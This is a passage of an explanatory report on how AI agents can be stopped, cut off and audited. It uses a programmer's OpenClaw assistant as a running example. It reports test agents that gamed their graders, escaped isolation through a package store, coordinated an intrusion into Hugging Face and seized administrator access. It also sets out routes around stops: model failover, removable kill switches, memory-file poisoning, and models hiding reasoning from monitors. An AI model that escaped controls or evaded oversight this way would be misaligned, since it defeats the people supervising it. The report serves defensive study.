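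Permissions can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. If *K*₀ is the set of things the programmer may do and *K*₁ to *K*ₙ are the sets passed down a chain of agents, the last agent may do only what appears in all of them:

*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Suppose the programmer can read mail, send mail and make payments. She lets the assistant read mail and make payments, and the assistant starts a child agent that may only read mail. The child cannot make a payment, even if a forged email leads it to request one.

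Tallam tested a small implementation of the decision-making part. It calculated the permissions correctly for all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegating agent lacked. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, while a typical agent action takes a tenth of a second to several seconds, so the decisions should not noticeably slow an agent. But the agents and the enforcement were simulated, so the tests don't establish whether the whole system could stop a real agent on a real network.

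The design also depends on the scaffold. Every scaffold has a point where it issues a tool call, but few expose plan formation, which Tallam considers the most valuable place to intervene. A scaffold that exposes only the action commit covers one of the seven points. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. People who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. The reasoning plane is a target for attackers, because anyone who took it over would control every decision.

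A self-employed programmer has few of the systems that the other four planes rely on. She could still adopt parts of the design, such as approval for new payees and a firewall that limits what scripts on her server can contact. The firewall would be especially useful against the mail-forwarding script because it still works after the scaffold can no longer monitor individual messages.

### When another model takes over

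Scaffold software can also undo a stop someone else has imposed. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains that when a model stops answering, OpenClaw first tries any other credentials the operator has for the same provider, then moves down a list of fallback models the operator has configured. The feature exists to keep agents working through outages, but a revoked key, an exhausted monthly allowance or a withdrawn model can also trigger it.

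Suppose the programmer uses Claude by default, with an OpenAI model as the first fallback and a model on her own computer as the second. Anthropic revokes her key at 2 p.m. OpenClaw's next request fails, and it marks the key as unusable for only ten minutes, because some providers briefly return this kind of error during outages. It then sends the work and the conversation so far to the OpenAI model. At 3 p.m. OpenAI closes her account too, and the local model takes over. No model provider can now stop the agent, but the programmer, her server host and the outside services still can.

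The result depends on her settings:

| Configuration | What happens when Anthropic revokes the key |
|---|---|
| Claude only | The run fails and she sees an error |
| Claude by default, with an OpenAI fallback | The OpenAI model can take over |
| The same, but she has specifically selected Claude for this conversation | The conversation stops; scheduled tasks may still use the fallback |
| Claude, then OpenAI, then a local model | The agent can continue even if both companies cut her off |

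OpenClaw switches models only when it has evidence that repeating the failed attempt is safe, so losing access to a model in the middle of a payment may end that task. The next message or scheduled task starts a new attempt. A local model may also be too weak for the job, or need a more powerful computer than a small rented server. Still, four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Kimi K2.5, which its developer has published for others to run, and they could send email and run commands.

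A provider that wants to stop one harmful job may do better to refuse the request first and close the account afterwards. If a model gives a final refusal, OpenClaw ends that turn and generally does not try another model, though it may retry some requests refused over cybersecurity on a different OpenAI model. But if the provider revokes the key, the agent can switch to a competitor's model.

OpenClaw also responds to a warning that OpenAI can return when an agent appears to have misinterpreted its task. It stops work in that conversation and holds any queued messages until the operator has reviewed the findings. The provider triggers this suspension and the scaffold carries it out, and neither could do this as well alone. The suspension works only because the maintainers wrote code to recognise the warning and the operator is running that code.

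### What the maintainers can and cannot change

The operator holds all of these controls, and OpenClaw's maintainers cannot use any of them on her machine. Their influence, which can be considerable, comes through new versions. In September 2026, OpenClaw by default blocked an agent working in one messaging service from sending messages through another. By October, the maintainers had reversed the default. Operators who updated got the new behaviour unless they had already chosen a setting.

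The programmer decides whether to install an update. OpenClaw's manual has instructions for automatic updates and for going back to an earlier version. The maintainers can publish a safer default, but it won't affect a copy that nobody updates. They have more direct control over services they host, such as ClawHub, the official marketplace for add-ons. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that ClawHub offers more than 56,000 add-ons. Removing one from the marketplace would prevent new downloads but not delete it from the programmer's server.

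A change to OpenClaw would not reach forks or reimplementations unless the people who run those projects adopted it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that companies often base their own private agents on open-source projects like OpenClaw. ZeroClaw uses the same add-ons as OpenClaw but was written from scratch in a different programming language.

A law could require the maintainers to build in a remote shutdown switch. Each copy might check a central server every few minutes and shut down if it received a signed instruction. But anyone could delete the check or install a fork without it. Making the switch hard to remove would mean preventing people from changing the code, and OpenClaw's licence expressly allows them to change it.

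The designers would also have to decide what happens when a copy cannot reach the server. If the copy keeps running, an operator can defeat the switch by blocking the connection. If it shuts down, a fault at the central server could stop every agent that still checks it, including ones doing useful or urgent work.

Such a switch would also attract attackers. Someone who stole the signing key could halt all the compliant copies at once. If the channel could do more than halt them, the attacker might gain access to programs that hold their owners' credentials and often run commands without asking. Requiring several people to sign each instruction and limiting the channel to halt commands would reduce the danger but not remove it.

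A remote switch would still work on agents run by the many operators who never edit the code. That could help if a faulty release made ordinary agents misbehave, since most of those operators would want their agents to stop. It would be least effective against people who deliberately use agents to cause harm, because they have the most reason to remove the switch.

The maintainers could reduce many ordinary risks without access to users' machines. They could turn sandboxing and approval prompts on by default, make `/stop` end background programs, and have it ask whether to disable scheduled tasks as well. Operators could reverse these changes, and old copies would not have them, but people who install the latest version and keep its default settings would get a stop command that can stop much more of the agent's activity.

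## Cutting off accounts, tools, servers and chips

Once OpenClaw has switched to a model on the programmer's own computer, no model provider can stop her assistant. But the assistant still needs her mailbox, her clients' repository and her payment account, and the companies that run them can block it without knowing which model or scaffold it uses. Her hosting company can suspend the server. Chip makers and electricity suppliers could in principle cut off the hardware, but controls further from the agent's actions tend to interrupt more unrelated work.

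### How an agent gets into an account

An agent usually doesn't need its owner's password, because many web services use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. When the programmer connects her mailbox, the mail company asks her to log in and approve a list of permissions (scopes), such as reading mail but not sending it. It then gives OpenClaw two tokens. The software sends the access token with every request, and that token typically expires soon. The refresh token lasts much longer, and OpenClaw uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires.

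If the programmer gives the assistant read-only access to an account, a forged email cannot make it send anything from that account. But a scope does not separate good uses of a permission from bad ones. Permission to send mail covers both a progress report to a client and 3,000 forwarded messages. An agent's access can also grow after approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments, and recommends a new approval each time someone adds a tool.

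Revoking a token does not always cut off access immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), which sets out the standard method, requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. This is because some access tokens are self-contained, so the mail server can verify one without contacting the login server that issued it. This is fast, but the mail server may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Other tokens are only references that the mail server has to look up each time, so the login server can refuse them as soon as they are revoked.

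Under this standard, a revocation request has to come from the software that holds the token, so a public authority could not submit one. The programmer can usually disconnect the software in her account settings instead, and the mail company can invalidate the tokens itself. Whoever does it should check that the token no longer works, because the login server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or does not recognise it. Someone who submitted the wrong token would see a success message while the right one still worked.

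In Microsoft's login system, Entra, access tokens last one hour by default, which can delay a cutoff. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, but they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. For its main email, chat and document services, it now sends an alert when an administrator disables an account or revokes its tokens. The alert normally takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because these services can reject a token before it expires, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) puts the normal lifetime at 60 to 90 minutes.

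The faster method works only where a service supports it. Azure DevOps, where companies store code, could take up to an hour to respond when an administrator deleted an account. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced that the service was adopting the alerts and that all customers were due to have them by mid-December 2025. Guest accounts are still excluded, according to Microsoft's documentation. A self-employed programmer may well be a guest in her clients' systems, so in an emergency a client might have to wait longer to cut off her assistant than to cut off an employee's.

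Revoking access is even harder when agents delegate work. If an agent can create a token with narrower permissions for a child agent without contacting the login server, that server may have no record of the child's token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation across such chains of delegation "largely unsolved", although standards for sharing security alerts between services could help. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers checking every token online or making tokens expire after about five minutes. Both options slow agents down, but the paper judges the delay from online checks acceptable in most cases.

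### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which an agent or a thief can keep using an account after something has gone wrong. It has three parts:

*W* = *D* + *C* + *R*

*D* is the time until someone detects the problem, *C* is the time they take to decide what to do, and *R* is the revocation delay, including the remaining life of any token that services cannot revoke immediately. If the agent performs *v* actions a minute, it can perform *v* × *W* actions before it loses access. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) multiplies the agent's speed by the revocation delay alone, and points out that the damage grows with both the agent's speed and the token's lifetime.

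Suppose a forged email leads the assistant to send a stranger its mailbox login, including the refresh token. The stranger's program starts copying 60 messages a minute. A security alert reaches the programmer after 20 minutes, and she spends 10 minutes working out which connection is responsible before she revokes it. The stranger's latest access token has 45 minutes left. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the mail service:

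| How the mail service handles revocation | Revocation delay | Exposure window | Messages copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts the access token until it expires | 45 minutes | 75 minutes | 4,500 |
| An alert reaches it after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 2,700 |
| It uses five-minute tokens, and the stranger has just renewed one | 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 2,100 |
| It checks every token online | Almost none | 30 minutes | 1,800 |

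Stopping OpenClaw would not help, because the copying program is on someone else's computer. If the programmer is asleep and sees the alert only after eight hours, the stranger can copy 29,400 messages even from a service that checks every token online. A service that accepts the old token for another 45 minutes would let the stranger copy 2,700 more, about 9%. For an agent that works overnight, faster detection would probably help more than faster revocation.

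A limit on the number of operations works even while everyone is asleep. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations, because time limits work poorly for fast agents. If the mailbox connection allowed 200 reads a day, the stranger could copy at most 200 messages that night. The limit would have to apply to the whole connection, or the stranger could bypass it by renewing the access token. Several agents can also exceed a shared limit together even if each stays within its own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes purchasing agents that stay within their individual allowances but buy two items between them when the task needed one. It suggests reserving part of the total before each purchase so that no other agent can use it.

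### A gateway between the agent and its tools

A tool gateway between the agent and the services it uses can enforce such limits. It is a separate program that holds the real credentials, receives each tool call and passes on only the calls its rules allow. OpenClaw's own Gateway is part of the scaffold, so it does not provide this separation. A tool gateway could block payments to new recipients, hold a message until the programmer approves it, or limit emails to ten an hour. Ideally it would run on another machine, where the agent could not change its rules.

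With a gateway, the programmer could cut off every tool at once without visiting each company's website. She could also suspend the agent's access without deleting its identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, partly because deleting an agent's identity can destroy the record of what it did.

The same paper lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, unusual patterns of calls and a change of model. The last trigger could partly close the gap that failover creates. If Anthropic revoked the programmer's key and OpenClaw switched to another model, the gateway could block OpenClaw's access to her payment account until she approved the change. To detect the switch, the gateway would also have to handle her requests to model providers.

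A gateway controls only the calls that go through it. If the programmer leaves a copy of her payment key in a file on the server, a script can use the key to contact the payment company directly. A firewall that allows outgoing connections only to the gateway would block this. The gateway also cannot cancel a request it has already passed on, such as the $900 transfer.

### Limits at banks and websites

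The services that receive the assistant's requests have their own limits, which work even if the programmer has no gateway. When the assistant pays by card, the seller's request goes through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. The programmer could give the assistant its own virtual card with a limit of $100 a month, or one that works only at her hosting company. Freezing the card would block new purchases, though a payment the bank had already approved might still go through. With bank transfers, the bank may delay a first payment to someone new. The bank can apply these controls without knowing that an AI agent is involved.

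Websites restrict automated visitors by limiting requests from each account or network address, showing puzzles meant for humans, or refusing connections from data centres. These measures hinder useful agents as well as harmful ones, and a persistent agent can look for a way around them. Checking permission for the particular action is more precise. The Australian gym could have prevented its August 2026 problem by letting visitors cancel only bookings they had made, without having to recognise that the visitor was an agent.

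### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test of a receiving service's defences came in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off the filters that normally block such work. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

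Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks and were trying to fool the software that graded them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading software worked.

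The package store was itself a kind of gateway, which OpenAI had installed so that agents could download software without direct internet access. The agents used it to get out. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be assumed fully robust, and that safeguards should be independent enough that one still works when another fails.

OpenAI also had earlier opportunities to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage, OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day.

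The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's monitoring connected several warning signs but did not mark the alert as critical, so nobody paged the on-call team immediately, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, describes how it revoked and replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and fixed the flaws. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

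OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

Hugging Face, which Perez credits with detecting and stopping the intrusion, locked out the agents only after many of them had already stopped. Those agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The attack was much weaker by the time of the lockout, and nobody knows whether the lockout would have worked as well a day and a half earlier. Some of the agents noticed that their credentials had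 stopped working. One thought the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover, so an agent may still be there if a service restores access too soon.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions in four and a half days. That is an average of about 163 an hour, which gives some idea of how much agents can do if a token is revoked an hour late. The damage to customers was small, as the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity tests.

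A receiving service can defend itself without anyone having to identify the agent. On 13 July, a public authority would not have known whom to send a stop order to, while Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials without asking anyone. However, Hugging Face needed help to understand the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Stricter filters at model providers can therefore slow down the victim's response as well as the attacker.

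Hugging Face could protect only itself, so OpenAI had to end the activity at its source. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had shut down all known work involving the research model's family by 23 July. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator here, running the model, the scaffold and the servers, so it had nearly every control that the programmer's example divides among several companies. But it didn't find evidence that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Even when one company holds all the controls, someone has to notice the problem and decide to act. The incident is weaker evidence of how customers' agents behave, because OpenAI normally applies more safeguards to them. OpenAI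 says that in preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

### Suspending the server

The company that rents the server to the programmer can stop the scaffold without her help. It can block the server's network connection, which leaves OpenClaw running but unable to reach anything outside the server. It can pause the virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with other customers' machines, and later resume it where it left off. It can also switch the machine off and keep its disk, which preserves any records stored there, or delete the disk as well, which destroys them. Any of the four would stop the mail-forwarding script on her server.

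The hosting company usually knows little about what it would be shutting down. It has the customer's name and payment details, and it can measure the server's processing and network use. It can often see which addresses the server contacts, and regular connections to a model provider would suggest that the server runs AI software. But encryption hides the prompts and tool calls on the network, and an agent that pays bills may look much like one that steals mail. A host could inspect an ordinary customer's disk or memory, but privacy rules and contracts may forbid it, and some newer servers encrypt memory to prevent it. A host will therefore often depend on a complaint from someone who has seen the harm.

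The host also needs to be careful about whom it suspends. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had taken over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and were using it as a base. Hugging Face contacted Modal to get them locked out. Closing the customer's whole account would have punished a victim. Modal was in a good position to cut off this base, but it could not end the attack, because OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's servers.

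An agent can also start again on another server, where the host that suspended it has no authority. OpenClaw is free to download, so an operator who has backed up its settings could have a new copy running at another hosting company, or on a Raspberry Pi at home, within minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar on their own. They worked in temporary environments that kept disappearing, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they downloaded their tools again and restored their communications each time.

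Suspending the server therefore works best when the services also revoke the credentials stored on it. Otherwise, a restored copy can keep using the programmer's mailbox and payment account. The host and the services have to coordinate, since neither can do the other's part.

A legal duty on hosts would need to account for how little they can see of their customers' work. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down certain customers' computing resources. A host can meet a requirement to be able to switch off an identified server, but a duty to find every harmful agent among its customers would require much closer surveillance and would still miss agents that ran elsewhere.

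### Licensing chips and cutting power

Some researchers have proposed AI chips that work only while they have a valid licence. James Petrie described one version, called offline licensing, in 2024. Each chip would check for a licence digitally signed by a regulator, and would stop working when the licence expired unless the owner installed a new one. The chip would not need an internet connection, and the regulator could shut it down by declining to renew the licence.

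Petrie argued that manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already appeared to have the necessary security features. Someone with physical access to a chip might defeat the check, though doing so on thousands of chips could be expensive.

Verifying that a chip's firmware is official is very different from requiring the chip to have a renewable licence to operate. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, but a stolen signing key would be as dangerous for chips as for a remote switch in OpenClaw. Current export controls provide no way to stop a chip that is already running.

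Even a perfectly secure licence would be a poor way to stop the programmer's assistant because, like a token with a very long life, it stays valid until it expires. If licences lasted 30 days and renewal dates were spread evenly, the average chip would keep working for 15 days after a regulator decided not to renew. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make accidental shutdowns more likely when renewals failed.

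The larger difficulty is that a model provider typically serves many customers on the same chips and can send each request to a different machine. Disabling one chip might delay the assistant by a fraction of a second before another took over. Disabling enough chips to stop it would cut off thousands of other customers. The scaffold would still keep running, because it uses an ordinary processor that an AI-chip licence would not cover. Refusing her key would be quicker and more precise.

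Chip licences make more sense against an organisation that has a large cluster and refuses to cooperate, such as one running a stolen model that no provider can withdraw. Perez proposes emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure layer. This could help when the people running a system cannot or will not stop it, but it would need to be reserved for harms serious enough to justify interrupting everyone else who depends on the same equipment. In July, OpenAI stopped running the research model and locked away the files containing it, so no infrastructure order was needed and the chips remained available for other work.

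Cutting the electricity to a data centre has the same problem, because one building may serve thousands of customers. Many data centres also have backup batteries and generators, so an order to the utility alone might not stop the machines for hours or days. At home, a person can cut the power to a single computer. The OpenClaw user who ran to her Mac mini to save her inbox could have unplugged it without affecting anyone else's computer, but she had to be in the same building to do it.

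## Reconstructing what an agent did from records held by different firms

Before the programmer can repair the damage or safely restart her stopped assistant, she has to work out what it did. Her server, mail company, model provider and payment company each hold part of the evidence about the $900 transfer.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes five conditions that the surviving evidence must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion. If the evidence fails any of them, the agent may still have behaved well, but nobody can establish that it did.

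### Five conditions for an audit

The first condition is action recoverability: the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity, the share of necessary details that survive for each recorded action. If OpenClaw's log shows when the payment tool ran and whether it succeeded, but not the amount or the payee, it covers the transfer with only two of the four details an auditor needs. If the log shows only the starting command of the mail-forwarding script, it covers one action in 3,001, or about 0.03%. An auditor would need the mail company's count to know that anything is missing.

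Lifecycle coverage means recording the context of an action, including failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Suppose the assistant first tried to send $1,000, ran into a $950 limit, and tried again with $900. A log of completed payments would show an ordinary $900 transfer but not that the assistant had reduced the amount to get under the limit. A missing approval entry is ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase may help.

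Policy checkability means that an auditor can tell from the record whether an action followed a rule. If the programmer's rule is that she must approve every payment to someone new, the auditor needs to know the payee, the earlier payees and whether she approved. If the software never stores approvals, the auditor can't tell whether any such payment followed the rule, whatever else the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field is enough to cause this. Whoever designs a log therefore decides in advance which rules anyone can check with it. Their framework covers only rules that a computer can check mechanically, which excludes an instruction such as "reveal nothing that could identify a client".

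Assigning responsibility requires tracing a chain from the software that acted back to the person it acted for. Here the chain might run from the payment tool to a child agent, then to the main assistant, and then to the programmer who told the assistant to pay her hosting bills. Recovering the chain does not settle who should bear the loss, because a stranger wrote the forged email and the programmer may have left approvals turned off.

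Reconstruction depends on evidence integrity, meaning whether the auditor can trust that nobody has altered the record. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are mathematically linked, and a log with digital signatures. An ordinary text file on the programmer's server has no protection.

None of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed has been shown to deliver a complete audit that meets all five conditions on a working agent. They scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of which they rated critical. About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These figures measure security rather than record quality, but a system that attackers can easily manipulate is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs.

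Raw counts can also mislead. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, the same scanner reported 680 findings but classed 615 as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. However, the scan also found an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to edit `MEMORY.md`, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. Such an edit could let an attacker cause a bad payment weeks later, and the log from the day of the payment might contain nothing to explain it.

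### Which firm holds which record

The programmer's own server has the fullest account, but each of the other companies can confirm something that she could otherwise invent or delete.

| Record holder | What it would normally have on the $900 transfer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mail company | The forged email and when it arrived | How the model responded to it |
| Model provider | The prompt containing the email, the model's payment request, and any result the scaffold sent back | The programmer's approval, and independent proof of payment |
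| Scaffold, on the programmer's server | The conversation, the tool call, the reply from the payment company, and any approval | What separate programs did after the scaffold started them |
| Payment company | The credential, amount, payee, time and outcome | Why the transfer happened, and whether the programmer, her agent or a thief requested it |
| Server host | When the server was running, and often which addresses it contacted | The contents of encrypted traffic |

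OpenClaw's maintainers would normally have no record of the transfer, because the assistant runs on the programmer's machine. They would therefore usually be unable to explain what it did, even if a law required them to.

### Following the $900

An investigator would try to establish what was requested, whether anyone approved it, whether it was carried out and what effect it had. Suppose the forged email arrives at 2:02 p.m. and the scaffold includes it in a prompt a few seconds later. The provider returns a request to pay $900 to a new payee, which appears in both the provider's records and the scaffold's log. Any approval appears only in the scaffold's log. The payment company records the instruction it received at 2:03 p.m. and, later, whether the money reached the recipient's bank.

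The investigation becomes harder if some of these records have gone:

| What has gone | What still shows the request | What still shows the approval | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Provider and scaffold | Scaffold | The full sequence, with outside confirmation of the request and the payment |
| The programmer's local log | Provider | Nothing | The model asked for the transfer and it happened, but she may or may not have approved it |
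| The provider's copy | Scaffold | Scaffold | The sequence looks complete, but the request and approval depend on a file she could have edited |
| Both | Nothing | Nothing | Someone used her credential to send $900 |

The payment company's record survives in every case, but it doesn't show whether the agent made the payment by mistake or the programmer made it herself and now regrets it. The provider may have deleted its copy without doing anything wrong, because the retention period had ended.

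Records of the July attack were similarly split: Hugging Face had records of the actions, but only OpenAI's records showed whose agents were responsible. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence a stop depends on. That would help when one company refuses to share its records, but it can't recover a deleted log.

Some information may survive in the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly changes a model's choice of words as it writes, leaving a hidden statistical signal that identifies which agent wrote each passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed about 82% to 87% of the tokens. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its attribution rate was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods they tested. The method could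 help show which agent wrote a payment request, but not whether the programmer approved it.

### Logs that expose tampering

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. The fingerprint *h* of each record *r* also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

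Suppose the $900 transfer is record 40 in a log of 60. If someone changes the amount to $90, the fingerprint of record 40 changes and no longer matches the one used in record 41. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from record 40 onwards. A digital signature prevents this only if that person does not have the signing key. If the key is on the programmer's server, the programmer or an agent with unrestricted access to the server could rewrite the log and sign it again.

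Someone else therefore needs to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. Tallam, whose design for interrupting agents also includes an audit system, tested this by deleting one record at random from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and adding a periodic attestation of the latest fingerprint raised this to 100%. Every deletion the chain missed had removed the final record, which no later record refers to. The chain would do worse in practice, because a person hiding a payment that has just gone through would deliberately delete the end of the log. Attestations also need to be frequent, because someone could still remove the records written since the last one.

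Checking and recording an agent's tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about a tenth of a second each minute for an assistant making 12 calls a minute. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed Aegis, the security scanner and the hidden-signal method, so these results need independent confirmation.

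Tamper-proofing also protects a record only after the software has written it. An operator who edits the scaffold can make it write false entries, and the chain will preserve them. Signing an old log later doesn't prove that nobody changed it before the signature. The payment company's separate record would therefore remain useful even if the programmer's log had the strongest protection available.

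### Linking the records

To use these records together, an investigator has to know which entries belong to the same event. Matching them by time and amount would probably work for the programmer, who makes few $900 payments. It would work much less well for a company whose thousand agents make identical $20 purchases through one account.

Tallam proposes putting shared identifiers in every record. The scaffold might number the run and send that number with the prompt and the payment instruction, so that the provider and the payment company could store it. Each record also points to the records before and after it, and to others in the same job, so an investigator can tell when one is missing. Each record includes the full chain of people and agents who passed on authority, the decision, the rule behind it, and whether each enforcement system carried out the decision.

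An investigator who has only some of the records can still narrow down what the agent may have done. Each additional record should rule out some possibilities, but never what actually happened. Tallam's test program achieved this in all 1,000 simulated jobs. But the result depends on every action passing through the system, so it would not hold for a mail-forwarding script that sends messages directly.

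Tallam leaves open how to join records across different clouds and organisations. A hash chain relies on one continuous set of records, but the programmer's provider might delete its part after 30 days while her payment company might keep its part for years. Each company also has its own rules about who may see the data. If a company keeps the fingerprints of deleted records, the rest of the chain can still be verified, but the deleted contents are gone. Nian and colleagues list a closely related unsolved problem: how several companies could reach a joint finding without giving any one of them the complete record.

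### Identifying the agent

A run number links the records of one job, but it doesn't show which agent did the job or who was responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent IDs for this purpose. Each ID would belong to one instance of an agent, with its own user, history and tools, so if two people ran the same version of OpenClaw, their agents would have different IDs. A child agent's ID could point back to the agent that created it.

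Existing identifiers only partly connect an agent's actions across firms. An OAuth token shows the payment company which connection was used, but it can't link that activity to what the agent did in the programmer's mailbox. An internet address may change, or several people may share it. Chan and colleagues also propose binding an agent to a legal identity, much as a number plate connects a car to its registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it when needed for legal action, as internet providers can identify customers in criminal investigations.

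IDs can be stolen, and they are useful only if the companies an agent deals with recognise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found that few offered anything similar. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that the receiving site could verify their origin. Seven agents published stable identifying labels and network addresses, while six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

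The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the problem. In August it opened a series of posts on agent identity with *Back to the Future*, in which Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which matters for audits because someone who steals the programmer's token leaves records in her name. The posts are early guidance and don't oblige a payment company to store an agent's ID or an operator to supply one.

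### What developers disclose

An operator choosing an agent often can't find out what records it will keep. Of the 30 agents in the Index, ten provided detailed traces of their actions and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

Public information about safety was even scarcer. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four companies commented substantively on the draft entries, so some developers may have good records and tests that they don't publish. The Index also does not include OpenClaw. Still, a regulator who relied on published documents would not know what to ask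 most of these companies for.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which may help an auditor learn why the model requested the $900 transfer, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

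Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests of AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without instructions.

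Pachocki and others at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable, although they base this on two imperfect measures. Deciding to pay a bill takes far less thought than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could easily request the payment without writing down a reason. An auditor should still read any reasoning that survives, but the prompt, the tool call and the payment record are firmer evidence of what happened.

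### Logging an agent at home

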